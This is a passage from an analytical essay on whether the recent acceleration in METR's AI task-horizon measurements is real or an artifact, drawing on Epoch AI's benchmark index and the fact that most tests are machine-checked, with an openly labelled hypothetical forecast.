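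But all three errors would have to affect the new suite at nearly full strength and in the same direction. One of them may not be an error at all, since METR considers the revised tasks better than the old ones. Leaving out failed human attempts also shortens horizons, by about half a doubling. An artifact of 1.8 doublings is possible, but one of half a doubling or a whole doubling is much more plausible. With one doubling removed, the horizon would have doubled every 5 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still faster than the long-run trend.

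The speed-up also appeared before METR changed its tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time was 196 days for all AIs and 109 days for those released since 2024. Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks from many builders, shows an acceleration too. It doesn't use human times, so mistakes in METR's time estimates can't have caused that acceleration. If the whole speed-up were an artifact, benchmark builders with different rules would all have had to make errors that favoured recent AIs.

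Different tests could show the same acceleration if they chose tasks by the same rule, and most of them do. Programs score nearly all of these tests, so tasks that a program can't check are mostly left out. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The agreement between tests is therefore good evidence that AIs have sped up on work that a program can check, but weak evidence about other work.

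This limitation could matter more for forecasts than any revision of METR's suite. Suppose the best AIs' horizon on work that people have to judge is 2.7 hours, a tenth of their horizon on tasks that a program can score, and doubles every 7 months. AIs would then reach month-long tasks that people have to judge in three and a half years, compared with nine and a half months for those a program can score. The 2.7 hours and the 7 months are invented, because nobody has yet measured a horizon for such work over several generations of AIs.
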